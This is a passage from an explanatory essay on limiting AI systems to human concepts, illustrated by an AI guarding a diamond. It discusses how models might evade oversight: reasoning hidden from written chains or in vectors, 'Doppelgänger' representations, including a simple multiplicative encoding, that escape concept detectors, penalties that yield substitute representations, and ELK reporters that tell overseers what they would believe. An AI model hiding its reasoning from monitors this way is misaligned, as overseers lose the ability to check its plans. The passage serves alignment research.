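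Lindsey reports two recent signs that written reasoning is becoming less useful for oversight. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models differ in other ways. But a model that can work out a plan for the diamond internally has less need to write it down.

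### Reasoning in vectors

Some researchers have removed the words from a model's reasoning. When a model reasons in writing, it turns a large vector into a single token at each step. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits of information. A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored with 16 bits each, can hold up to 65,536 bits. Much of that capacity may be useless for the next step, but the model could pass on far more information by using the vector itself as its next input. This is often called neuralese.

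In 2024, Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a small model called Coconut to reason in vectors instead of written sentences. On a logic test that requires planning through a network of statements, it answered 97% of questions correctly in about 14 steps, compared with 77.5% in 49 steps for the same model with written reasoning. The researchers attributed this to a vector's ability to keep several possible next steps open, while a sentence usually specifies one. On grade-school mathematics, however, Coconut scored 34%, compared with 43% for written reasoning.

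People need a translator to read reasoning done in vectors. With Anthropic's method, describing 14 vectors would take about 7,000 tokens, while the written reasoning used only 49. The descriptions might also contain false details, and they would come from a separate model that has no influence on the answer. An AI company that switched to vectors would therefore use less computation for reasoning but probably use more for oversight, unless it stopped reading most of the reasoning.

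### Human words and human concepts

Even a complete and honest record in English wouldn't show that a model reasons in human concepts. Suppose an AI's nearest category to "diamond" also includes good glass copies. If a thief swaps the diamond for a glass copy, the AI writes "the diamond is safe". It is using the closest English word for its category, not lying or writing in code. A guard who reads the record fills in the rest of the human concept, including that a diamond is made of carbon.

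If the AI's category matches "diamond" in nearly every case and differs only for good copies, the mismatch is harder to correct than a swap of "red" and "blue". A guard who discovers the swap can exchange the two words and read everything else normally, but no such exchange corrects the AI's use of "diamond". Training on human text also makes the mismatch harder to notice, because it teaches a model to use the word as people do in ordinary sentences.

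Translators add a further complication because they have to be taught how to write. Anthropic's verbalizer started from Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a model would be thinking, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge introduces unknown biases. Familiar concepts in a translation may therefore come from those guesses instead of the activations. Some information may also be impossible to put into words. For example, a model with an implanted backdoor may be unable to state what triggers it, even though other methods can detect the trigger.

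Editing a translation is a better test than reading it. Researchers could change "diamond" to "glass copy" in the description of an AI's activation, convert the edited text back into an activation, and steer the AI with the difference. They would first need to confirm that such edits can change the AI's plans. If the AI then guards the copy as carefully as the diamond, the distinction people make between the two probably plays little part in how it plans.

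## How a model can think about something without using the concept for it

Changing "diamond" to "glass copy" inside a model tests only the structure that researchers have identified as "diamond". If the model also tracks the stone in some other way, a guard could read every use of the concept and still miss a theft. This is the main theoretical objection to concept restriction, and Benson-Tilsen described it in *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* (2022).

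### One thing, two structures

A conceptual Doppelgänger is a second structure in a mind that serves some of the same functions as a concept without being recognisable as that concept. The two may be in different parts of the mind, come up in different situations, or lack any link that marks them as about the same thing.

Before people knew that the morning star and the evening star were both Venus, they had two concepts of one planet. Someone who could read only their thoughts about the evening star would have missed whatever they had learned from watching Venus at dawn, even though nobody was hiding anything.

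Benson-Tilsen also imagines a person with a brain injury who talks as though blind but can still reach for objects accurately. Asked about the coffee cup on the table, the person denies seeing it and adds that coffee cups in general hold a bit less than a pint. Then they pick it up by the handle. Their speech and their grasp both depend on knowledge about cups, but the knowledge that guides their hand does not inform what they say. Similarly, whatever guides a model's actions could fail to inform its written reasoning.

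People in politics may have one idea of a subject for press conferences and another for making decisions about it, whether deliberately or not.

An AI guarding a diamond could plan to move an object with a density of 3.5 grams per cubic centimetre from one set of coordinates to another. If nothing connects those numbers to the unit labelled "diamond", the unit could stay inactive throughout the theft.

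### Why a search might miss the second structure

One remedy is to search the model for anything that carries a lot of information about diamonds. Benson-Tilsen thinks this might expose blatant deception, in which a model stages fake thoughts with one concept and plans with an exact copy of it. But a Doppelgänger can take forms that are much harder to find:

- A partial one covers only what a task needs, such as the stone's weight and shape. It has little in common with the full concept and fits many other objects.
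- An implicit one is a skill, like a cyclist's balance. The model handles the diamond correctly, but there is no stored statement about diamonds to read.
- A diffuse one is spread through other skills, such as opening locks and estimating prices. Each contains a little knowledge about diamonds, so no single part stands out.
- A temporary one exists only while the model needs it. The model builds it from ideas like carbon and hardness, and at any other time an inspector finds only those ideas.
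- An external one is kept outside the model, perhaps in a file that calls the diamond "item 7".
- One built from unfamiliar categories may have no part that matches a human word, even if together the parts pick out diamonds perfectly.

A Doppelgänger can also be encrypted, which takes very little machinery. Let d be +1 if the diamond is in the room and −1 if it isn't. The model picks r at random from +1 and −1, and stores r and s, where

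s = d × r, so r × s = d × r² = d.

Neither stored number alone contains any information about the diamond, and no weighted sum of the two correlates with d, but a later layer can recover d exactly by multiplying them.

There is some experimental evidence of diffuse concepts. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports that an image generator could still draw dogs after all 14 neurons identified for "dog" were switched off. The paper concludes that the information was spread across the network, although the search may have missed some neurons specific to dogs.

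### X and only X

When the same researchers switched off the neurons for "Van Gogh", the painter's style disappeared, but some unrelated pictures also got worse, including those of a "realistic man". The neurons were evidently used for more than Van Gogh. This is an example of the X-and-only-X problem, which Benson-Tilsen describes as a mirror image of the Doppelgänger problem. A mind may use one element to understand several things, so it is hard to know everything it understands through that element. Someone who tells an AI to fetch the coffee wants "fetch the coffee" to mean only that. Leakage in a concept layer is a measured case of the same problem.

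Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied the problem in a network small enough to trace completely. It compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. In one version, the researchers made two features, A and B, point in opposite directions along the same line, so the network stored only their difference:

position on the line = B − A.

The position is −0.3 both when A is 0.3 and B is absent, and when A is 0.6 and B is 0.3, so nobody can tell from the position alone which case it is. Erasing the line to remove B more than doubled the network's error on A.

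The researchers also trained the network to stop reporting B while keeping its internal representation fixed. The output's score for detecting B fell from 0.85 to 0.50, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Restoring a single number, the bias of B's output, brought the score back to 0.82. So when a "diamond" unit stops activating, the model may still have the concept. When training could also change the internal representation, restoring the bias no longer worked, and a simple classifier found almost no trace of B, but more flexible classifiers still found some.

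Networks sometimes arrange features this way without being forced to. Features A and B ended up in nearly opposite directions in 5% of training runs when they occurred independently, and in 48% when the researchers did the most to keep them from occurring together. A diamond and its glass copy are rarely on the same pedestal, so a model that is short of space might store them on one line.

### Why penalties produce substitutes

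Designers who don't want an AI to use a concept could penalise the AI whenever a detector finds it. Benson-Tilsen expects this to create Doppelgängers by default. Suppose engineers don't want an AI that cleans the vault to think about the diamond, and they train it to minimise

task loss + λ × (reading of the "diamond" detector).

The AI still has to clean around the stone without knocking it over. Losing track of the stone raises the task loss, and representing it in the usual way raises the penalty, so the total loss is lowest when the AI keeps the information in a form that the detector doesn't register. Training can find such a form without the AI intending to deceive.

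Networks can quickly rebuild a deleted concept if it helps with the task. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) took a small language model trained to spot names in text and deleted the half of its neurons most closely associated with place names. Its F1 score, which combines the share of names it finds with the share of its answers that are correct, fell from 0.94 to 0.03. After two more passes through the training data, the score was back to 0.92. The concept had reappeared in earlier layers, in neurons that used to respond to similar things and now responded to both those and place names. Because the retraining data included the correct labels, the experiment shows how easily a network relearns a useful concept, not that the concept survived the deletion.

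Other experiments left the neurons in place and removed or penalised a concept's direction in the internal representations. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a model that loses one fixed direction for a concept encodes the concept along another, where a newly trained detector can find it. If the researchers keep updating the direction they remove, the model encodes the concept nonlinearly, as in r × s, and only a nonlinear detector can read it. In a milder case reported in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a fixed detector stopped flagging harmful text because the model's representations had drifted past its threshold, but a new detector could still have separated harmful from harmless text.

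The results also depend on how the training uses the detector. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), newly trained detectors consistently recovered high accuracy, and one training method kept toxicity much easier to detect than another did. Deleting a concept from a concept layer may also fail to remove it fully. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) points out that the remaining concepts may partly encode the deleted one. For example, if "diamond" is deleted, "jewellery" and "hardness" may still carry most of the same information.

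Penalties produce substitutes, but researchers found the ones in these experiments because they knew which concept they were looking for and had labelled examples to train a new detector on. A diamond's owner can label only the cases they can judge, so they can't label a theft that fools them.

### Two reporters with the same answers

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to align powerful AI, also used a diamond to examine this situation. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a diamond kept in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. An AI considers possible plans, predicts what a camera would show after each, and chooses one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

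The AI's model of the world must represent such tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict the video correctly. ARC therefore wants to train a second component, the reporter, to read the model's internal state and answer questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a truthful answer when people can't check it.

People can train the reporter on cases where they are sure what happened, but two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The direct translator reads the diamond's state from the part of the model that represents it, and reports that. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that belief.

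| Event | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | "Still there" | "Still there" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief takes it after faking the video | Diamond | "Gone" | "Still there" |

The two reporters give different answers only when the video is faked, and people can't label that case correctly. If they label it anyway, they make the same mistake as the simulator, so their label favours the simulator. The reporters resemble the two ideas in the press-conference example, since one answers from the model's information about the stone and the other from what people will believe about it.

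Christiano and colleagues considered ways to make training more likely to produce the translator. One was to penalise complexity, since the simulator needs a model of human reasoning while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary gets longer as the AI's model of the world gets larger and stranger, and eventually simulating a person is simpler.

They could also reward a reporter for answering from an early stage of the AI's prediction, before the AI has worked out what the camera will show. But suppose a thief fakes the video first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the video is fake, people will believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is not yet settled. The simulator, which reports what people will believe, can therefore answer earlier than a reporter that says whether the diamond is actually safe.

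The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to the main types. One proposal was to reject any reporter that could easily be adapted to predict human behaviour, but a scrambled simulator would pass that test. Another used a series of thefts in which the thief raises a fake screen in front of the camera faster each time, until it goes up between two frames. The translator would give much the same answer throughout, while the simulator would suddenly switch from "gone" to "still there", so training could penalise sudden changes. But this requires a way to tell which situations are similar, and similar descriptions can have opposite meanings. If the AI describes the world in sentences, for example, adding "not" barely changes the description but reverses its meaning.

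ARC rejects a method if a single plausible case defeats it, so these counterexamples don't show how often the methods would fail in practice. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem with a similar limit, about training that judges an AI only by its behaviour. Even if the evaluators never make a mistake during training, the AI may learn to tell them what they would believe, provided they would be wrong in some other situation. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not that it is likely. If the evaluators do make mistakes during training, and the AI can learn to predict them, every sufficiently capable AI will learn to simulate the evaluators.

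Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Even then, an AI with exactly our concept of "diamond" could still tell us what we would believe about the diamond instead of what it knows. Restricting the AI to human concepts would make the translator's dictionary much shorter, but wouldn't guarantee that training produces the translator.

The theorem doesn't cover training that involves looking inside the AI, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) now wants to make possible. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to distinguish predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that it will only appear to stay. The idea is roughly that the model normally predicts that the camera will show a diamond because there is one in the vault. If it makes the same prediction for a different reason, something may be wrong, even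 if nobody has found its concept of a diamond. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says ARC is trying to find explanations for models' predictions automatically, and gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### Could a special language prevent substitutes?

In the comments on *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* in 2025, Benson-Tilsen raised the Doppelgänger problem as an objection to Q Home's safety rule, which limits an AI to variables that people can easily comprehend or control. Benson-Tilsen argued that the rule would be especially hard to enforce if the overseers can't use the forbidden concepts to recognise them.

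Q Home replied that the AI would have to think in the special language, which lets people measure each concept's complexity. If concepts below a certain complexity can't produce strange ways of completing a task, limiting the AI to those concepts should make a harmful Doppelgänger impossible. The AI could still have a second, unrecognised concept of the diamond, but that concept would have to obey the same limit. A limit on complexity is harder to get around than a ban on one concept, because replacing a concept with an equally complex one doesn't help.

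Benson-Tilsen thought this only moved the problem. In Q Home's scheme, simple models check more complex ones, which may contain knowledge people lack. Benson-Tilsen couldn't see how anything in that chain would do the novel thinking and keep it answerable to human values, and so objected that asking for a safe and useful language of this kind restates the whole alignment problem. Q Home's answer depends on the ordering of variables. Q Home acknowledged that without this ordering, matching the diamond between neighbouring models merely restates ontology identification.

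Q Home's reply works only if all of the AI's thinking happens in the language, harmful shortcuts require complex concepts, and the measure detects complexity that arises from combining simple parts. The earlier example of a photograph held in front of a camera puts the second premise in doubt. The third may fail because a language rich enough for general reasoning can usually describe another language. An AI might therefore follow thousands of simple rules for rearranging symbols and do its real planning in the symbols. Q Home could answer that the measure applies to the whole arrangement, but nobody has yet defined a measure that does this.

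Benson-Tilsen's objection assumes that any mind capable of killing everyone must do a great deal of truly novel thinking, which Benson-Tilsen considers likely but controversial. It also assumes that no fixed language could express that thinking while keeping it safe. If either assumption is false, the objection is much weaker. Even if both are true, a restricted AI might be good enough to guard a diamond, as long as the job doesn't require ideas that the language can't express.

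## Tasks that need concepts people do not have

Unlike guarding a diamond, some jobs may depend on something nobody has a concept for. An AI restricted to human concepts would then lack that information, and might also misjudge the concepts it does have.

### Concept frustration

*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a flatworlder who navigates the Earth with two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. When the flatworlder dives into the ocean, they get closer to both, which they can't make sense of without a concept of depth. Parisini and colleagues call this contradiction concept frustration, after a term from the physics of magnets.

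Their test uses three similarities, each between −1 and 1. Z compares two known concepts, while S₁ and S₂ compare each of them with a third, unnamed concept. The three are frustrated if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂).

Suppose a jeweller has the concepts "sparkles" and "resists scratches", and stones that sparkle tend to resist scratches, so Z = 0.7. Some stones have a coating that makes them sparkle more but scratch more easily, so S₁ = 0.6 and S₂ = −0.5. The jeweller has no concept for this coating. The product S₁S₂ is −0.3 while Z is positive, so the concepts are frustrated, with a strength of 0.3. If the coating also protected against scratches (S₂ = 0.5), the signs would match and the jeweller would notice nothing odd.

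To find such cases, the researchers train three models on the same internal representations. A concept bottleneck provides a direction q for each known concept. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks representations down into simple features without using any labels, provides directions d for possible unnamed concepts. The third model is an ordinary classifier that does the task without restrictions. The researchers then compare directions by how they affect this classifier's answer:

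similarity(q, d) = qᵀFd / √(qᵀFq × dᵀFd), where F is the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ.

Here p is the probability the classifier gives to one of two answers, and g is the direction in which its answer changes fastest. The average covers only borderline cases, with p between 0.2 and 0.8.

The method can detect frustration only if the classifier relies on different directions for different inputs. If g pointed the same way for every input, each similarity would be exactly 1 or −1 and the signs would always match.

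### What a missing concept costs

Parisini and colleagues first simulated the flatworlder's problem. Average frustration was 0.20 on a round Earth and 0.13 on a flat one, where it should be near zero because depth has no effect on the two distances. The round-Earth result is also hard to interpret. The simulation spread depths evenly from the surface to the centre, which gives the two distances a slightly positive overall correlation of about 0.14. The distances don't contradict each other, because they rise together and both shrink with depth.

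A larger simulation, with 600 artificial datasets, measured the cost of hiding some concepts from the bottleneck:

| Hidden concepts | Accuracy of unrestricted classifier | Accuracy of concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the known ones | 93.5% | 78.3% |
| Reinforce the known ones | 93.6% | 71.8% |
| Contradict the known ones | 93.6% | 69.9% |

The bottleneck was 15 to 24 points less accurate than the unrestricted classifier. Judging by the last two rows, contradiction accounts for only about two of those points, so most of the loss came from missing concepts in general. The bottleneck also estimated the known concepts less accurately when hidden ones contradicted them, so someone reading its concept layer would have had less reason to trust the concepts they did understand.

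For data of this simple kind, the paper derives the best accuracy that anyone could reach with the known concepts alone:

best accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) × arctan √(A/B).

A is the part of the variation in the outcome that the known concepts can predict, and B is the rest. The limit is 75% if A and B are equal, and about 90% if A is nine times B. More training can't raise this limit, because the formula assumes the best possible use of the known concepts. Frustration can lower it further by reducing A when a hidden concept's effect cancels that of a known one.

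The researchers also tried two real tasks. In the first, a bottleneck had to recognise sarcastic headlines using positive and negative sentiment as its concepts. Adding the intensity of the sentiment reduced frustration between the first two concepts from 0.045 to 0.005, and accuracy rose from 73% to 81%. In the second, it had to tell gulls from terns in photographs. Adding the wing pattern reduced frustration from 0.068 to 0.006, and accuracy rose from 64% to 76%. The drops in frustration were barely statistically significant (p = 0.049 for both), and the gains in accuracy were not (p = 0.058 and 0.097).

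In both tasks, the missing concept was an ordinary human one that the researchers had left out on purpose. The method may help designers notice that their list of concepts is incomplete, but it doesn't show whether people could understand what is missing. It also requires an unrestricted model for comparison, which is harmless for sorting birds but less so if the restriction was meant to avoid building a powerful AI whose reasoning people can't understand.

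### Chess concepts that grandmasters lacked

Chess is a better place to look for concepts that people lack, because programs have long played it better than any person. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many human chess concepts in its internal representations (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). This fits the natural abstraction hypothesis.

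The overlap may be smaller in a program's deeper layers, where it makes its decisions. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different program, which plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50–65%.

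Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not, then tried to teach them to people. They represented a concept as a list of numbers v, most of them zero. When AlphaZero considers a move, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the one it preferred with worse ones and looked for a v such that

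v · (representation of preferred position) ≥ v · (representation of worse position)

at every step. Such a v might represent what the preferred plan was trying to achieve, or avoid losing.

They then applied two filters. For the first, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. For the second, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the concept better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the rest. At those rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

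Four grandmasters, all of whom had won world championship titles, each solved chess puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or an explanation for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
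| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47% correct, counting an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to that square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, so AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which players normally consider a bad trade. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. Players already knew each of these ideas, but not this way of combining them.

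The grandmasters plausibly learned something specific, but there were only four of them, and Schut and colleagues point out that the puzzles may simply have encouraged them to look for strange moves. The researchers had ruled out a similar explanation for the earlier version of AlphaZero by also training it on random positions, which helped much less. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters. The filters also favoured concepts that were easy to pass on, so the study can't show how many of the other concepts people could learn.

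The researchers had trouble putting the concepts into words, and they acknowledge that it isn't obvious what two puzzles based on the same concept have in common. A grandmaster might therefore learn to use a concept without being able to state it. That could be enough to play better, but a guard who wants to rule out a theft needs to know what a concept in a plan covers.

### Learning the machine's vocabulary

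Been Kim, one of the researchers on the AlphaZero study, thinks people should generally respond to unfamiliar machine concepts by learning them. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) draws human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles. Her example of a concept outside a listener's circle is the Korean *jeong*, an affection that grows slowly and is weaker than love. A foreigner has to learn a lot about Korean culture to understand it. Similarly, Go players still discuss the 37th move of a 2016 game in which the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but can't say what general idea was behind it.

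Kim also argues that researchers deceive themselves when they assume that everything in a machine fits human concepts. A popular method marks the pixels that supposedly mattered for a network's decision. Kim and others scrambled a trained network so that its answers became random, and the marked images looked almost the same as before. People had found the explanations convincing because they were in familiar terms.

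*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for concepts that people or machines lack. A good new word, such as "doomscrolling", is general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. A new word also reminds people that a machine's concept may differ from the familiar one it resembles.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely accept the objection that existing words can describe anything at sufficient length, but they compare this to describing a house every time instead of saying "house". Another objection is that the gap between human and machine concepts will close as models improve, but the three researchers expect it to widen once machines surpass people. They also stress that naming a concept is not the same as understanding it, so a new word helps only if the learner can understand what it means.

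Their method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word, using examples of answers that fit the concept and answers that don't. In one trial, a model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so 100 guesses would include a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. Its guesses varied much more when the prompt included a new word for variety.

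Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method further on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. They trained words for seven kinds of answer, such as very short or flattering ones, and measured

share of the gap closed = (score with the new word − ordinary score) / (score of the training examples − ordinary score).

The new words closed 92% of the gap on average. The researchers also asked the model what each word meant and put a summary of its replies in the prompt instead of the word. The summaries closed 83% of the gap, so the model's descriptions were often accurate enough to use.

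Some of the descriptions would have misled a human reader. The model offered "lack" as a synonym for a new word that meant "in a single sentence". Although this looked like a mistake, the average length of the answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 when the researchers asked for "a lack answer". The word also shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. So an ordinary English word can have a meaning for models that people don't expect, and a guard who read "lack" in a plan would have no reason to suspect it.

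People had defined most of the concepts in these tests in advance. One exception was a word for answers that a Gemini model would consider more probable, a quality people don't usually look for. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the word, compared with 28% when it saw examples instead. Gemma learned the concept, but the experiment didn't test whether people could. Coined words can also hide behaviour. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tied unwanted behaviour to a new word during training and then removed the word. The behaviour became hard to trigger but remained in the model.

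### What AI mathematics shows

In late 2026, AI systems proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades, and people could check them. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports the committee's complaint that the proof rests on earlier human work without crediting it properly. OpenAI also published a faster method for multiplying large matrices, and outside researchers have since independently proved that it works, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

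This is good evidence that an AI can go well beyond what people have achieved and still express the result in terms they can follow. A computer-checked proof must use a language with fixed rules, and every new term must ultimately be defined using terms people already had. This suggests that restricting the concepts in an AI's final answer may only slightly limit what it can achieve, at least in mathematics.

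The finished proofs don't show that the AI could have found them while thinking only in human concepts. It may have searched with internal representations that correspond to nothing in the proofs, much as AlphaZero's moves are legal chess moves however it chose them. To find out, researchers would have to restrict a comparable system's reasoning to human concepts and give it the same problems.

Even definitions built entirely from familiar terms can be impossible to follow without new words. Suppose a proof introduces 30 definitions. The first uses a familiar term twice, and each of the others uses the previous definition twice. Written out in full, the last one contains the familiar term 2³⁰ times, which is more than a billion. A mathematician can still follow it by learning the definitions one at a time. Anyone writing a rule that allowed only existing human concepts would have to decide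 whether such definitions count.

A computer can confirm every step of a mathematical proof even if nobody understands why the proof works. Most other work cannot be checked this way. For example, no program can confirm that a plan will keep a diamond safe.

### Ants with human helpers

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers a much larger gap. People can't give examples of options that no human could think of, so Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them and tells the story through those humans' memoirs. He assumes the alignment works as intended and asks whether the ants should be happy with it.

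In the first memoir, the humans do only jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters. This is close to strict concept restriction. The humans never develop a theory of disease, so when an infection spreads through the colonies, they have no idea what to do.

The restriction is looser in a later memoir. The humans may study whatever they like, but may take only actions that ants would recognise. They discover that a fungus is killing the ants and lead infected ones away from the colony. They could also develop a treatment, but they may not use it because it is too far beyond what ants understand. As a result, many colonies collapse.

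Removing the limits is dangerous too. In another memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the ants. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. Conitzer also imagines a council that tries to work out what ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. Its members disagree, and the question may have no answer, because ants with that understanding would no longer be much like ants.

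People might be able to learn the concepts they lack, unlike ants, which can't learn what a fungus is. Conitzer finds this more plausible than the idea that AI will stop only slightly ahead of us, but he sees no reason to be confident that people can understand everything important. He points out that people have made little progress in a century towards an intuitive understanding of quantum physics.

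That example can also support the opposite conclusion. Physicists without a good intuition for quantum mechanics can still calculate with it, check one another's work and build devices that depend on it. Language and mathematics let people extend their concepts in ways ants can't, and the grandmasters' results suggest that examples can help even when verbal explanations don't. The ant analogy therefore probably exaggerates the problem for an AI only moderately ahead of people, but it is harder to dismiss for one as far ahead of us as we are of ants.

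Extending the vocabulary also takes time. According to Kim, coaches can spend months teaching players of this level one new thing, while an AI might form many new concepts during a single task. Its designers could let it use a new word before anyone understood it, but people could only partly read its plans. Making the AI wait until people had learned the word would be safer, but its help might come too late. If a disease were spreading fast, people might have to choose between refusing a treatment and approving one they didn't understand.

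## Writing human values in formal, machine-readable form

An AI whose values are written in a formal language could reason with concepts that people don't have, because people would need to understand only its goal. But they would have to write that goal exactly, and the format they choose affects which goals they can express.

### Four formats

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and the AI chooses the action with the highest expected value, as in Demski's two formulas. The numbers make trade-offs easy to express. Suppose the diamond's survival is worth 1 and an injury to a person costs L. If tackling a thief raises the diamond's chance of survival from 50% to 99% but carries a 2% risk of injuring him, the AI should tackle him when

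0.99 − 0.50 > 0.02 × L,

which means whenever L is below 24.5. The designers therefore have to choose L, and a number that suits a bruise will be far too small for a broken neck.

Deontic logic is the logic of duty and permission. It writes O(p) for "p is obligatory" and defines the other ideas from that:

forbidden: F(p) = O(¬p)

permitted: P(p) = ¬O(¬p)

This suits instructions like "never leave the vault unlocked, but you may open it for the owner". The basic version has no numbers, so it treats leaving the door open for a minute and leaving it open all night as breaches of the same duty.

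Temporal logic adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Engineers use it to check that a circuit or program can never reach a forbidden state. The order to protect the diamond could become

always ( in_vault(diamond) ∧ ¬∃p harmed(p) ),

meaning that at every moment the diamond is in the vault and there is no person p who is harmed. Given a list of what is in the vault and who is harmed at each moment, a program can check this formula without any judgement. All the judgement goes into making the list. Someone has to define "diamond" so that it excludes a glass copy, and "in the vault" so that it covers a stone on the threshold. "Harmed" is worse. As written, the formula becomes false as soon as anyone anywhere stubs a toe. It then stays false whatever the AI does, so the AI no longer has a reason to prefer a safe diamond to a stolen one. Limiting the formula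 to harm that the AI causes would help, but then "causes" needs a definition too.

Law written as code consists of conclusions with conditions and exceptions. People have much more practice with this format than with formal statements of morality, because legislators have written conditions and exceptions for centuries.

### A nationality law as a program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translated most of a 1981 British law into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Fariba Sadri, then a student, did the work in two months without legal help. Her translation covered about 50 of the act's 73 pages in roughly 500 rules.

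Under section 1(1), a child born in the United Kingdom after the act took effect is a citizen if either parent is a citizen or has settled there. In symbols, with ← for "if", the rule is roughly

citizen(x, from y, by 1.1) ← born_in_UK(x) ∧ birthday(x, y) ∧ y ≥ 1 January 1983 ∧ qualifying_parent(x, y).

Prolog works backwards from the conclusion. To determine whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984, the program searched for rules that would make him one and prompted the user for any missing facts, such as his birthplace and his father's name. It then confirmed that he was a citizen and could list the rules it had used.

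The programmers translated the act largely by trial and error. Under the act, a man was the father only of his legitimate children, but a later marriage could make a child legitimate. The programmers therefore had to replace "z is a parent of x" with "z is a parent of x on a certain date", and change every rule that mentioned parents. As the program grew, it became mostly a matter of luck whether a small change was easy to make.

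The rule on abandoned babies caused a deeper problem. The act treats a newborn found abandoned in the country as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. But Prolog normally treats anything it cannot prove as false. If nobody knows who the parents are, the program can't prove that either of them qualifies, so it refuses citizenship, the opposite of the intended result. Sergot and colleagues got around this by having the program ask the user.

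They also found that the act has no provision for ending the child's citizenship if someone later identifies the parents and neither qualifies. Presumably, it should lapse in that case.

The program assumed that vague conditions such as "good character" held and attached them to its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, *if* he is of good character". This works for nationality because vague phrases appear only in the details, while most of the decision depends on dates, birthplaces and parents. But in an order to protect a diamond without harming anyone, the most important word, "harming", is vague. An answer such as "this plan is acceptable, if it harms nobody" would leave the main question to the user.

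### Rules as code

Governments now use similar methods under the name "rules as code". The OECD's *Cracking the Code* defines this as a government publishing an official version of its rules that computers can process. *Rules as Code in practice* (Lindqvist, 2026) reports that the Dutch tax administration makes over 50 million decisions a year with rule-based systems, and that Denmark tests every new law to make sure it can work digitally. It also reports that agencies duplicate one another's work and have trouble getting beyond pilot projects.

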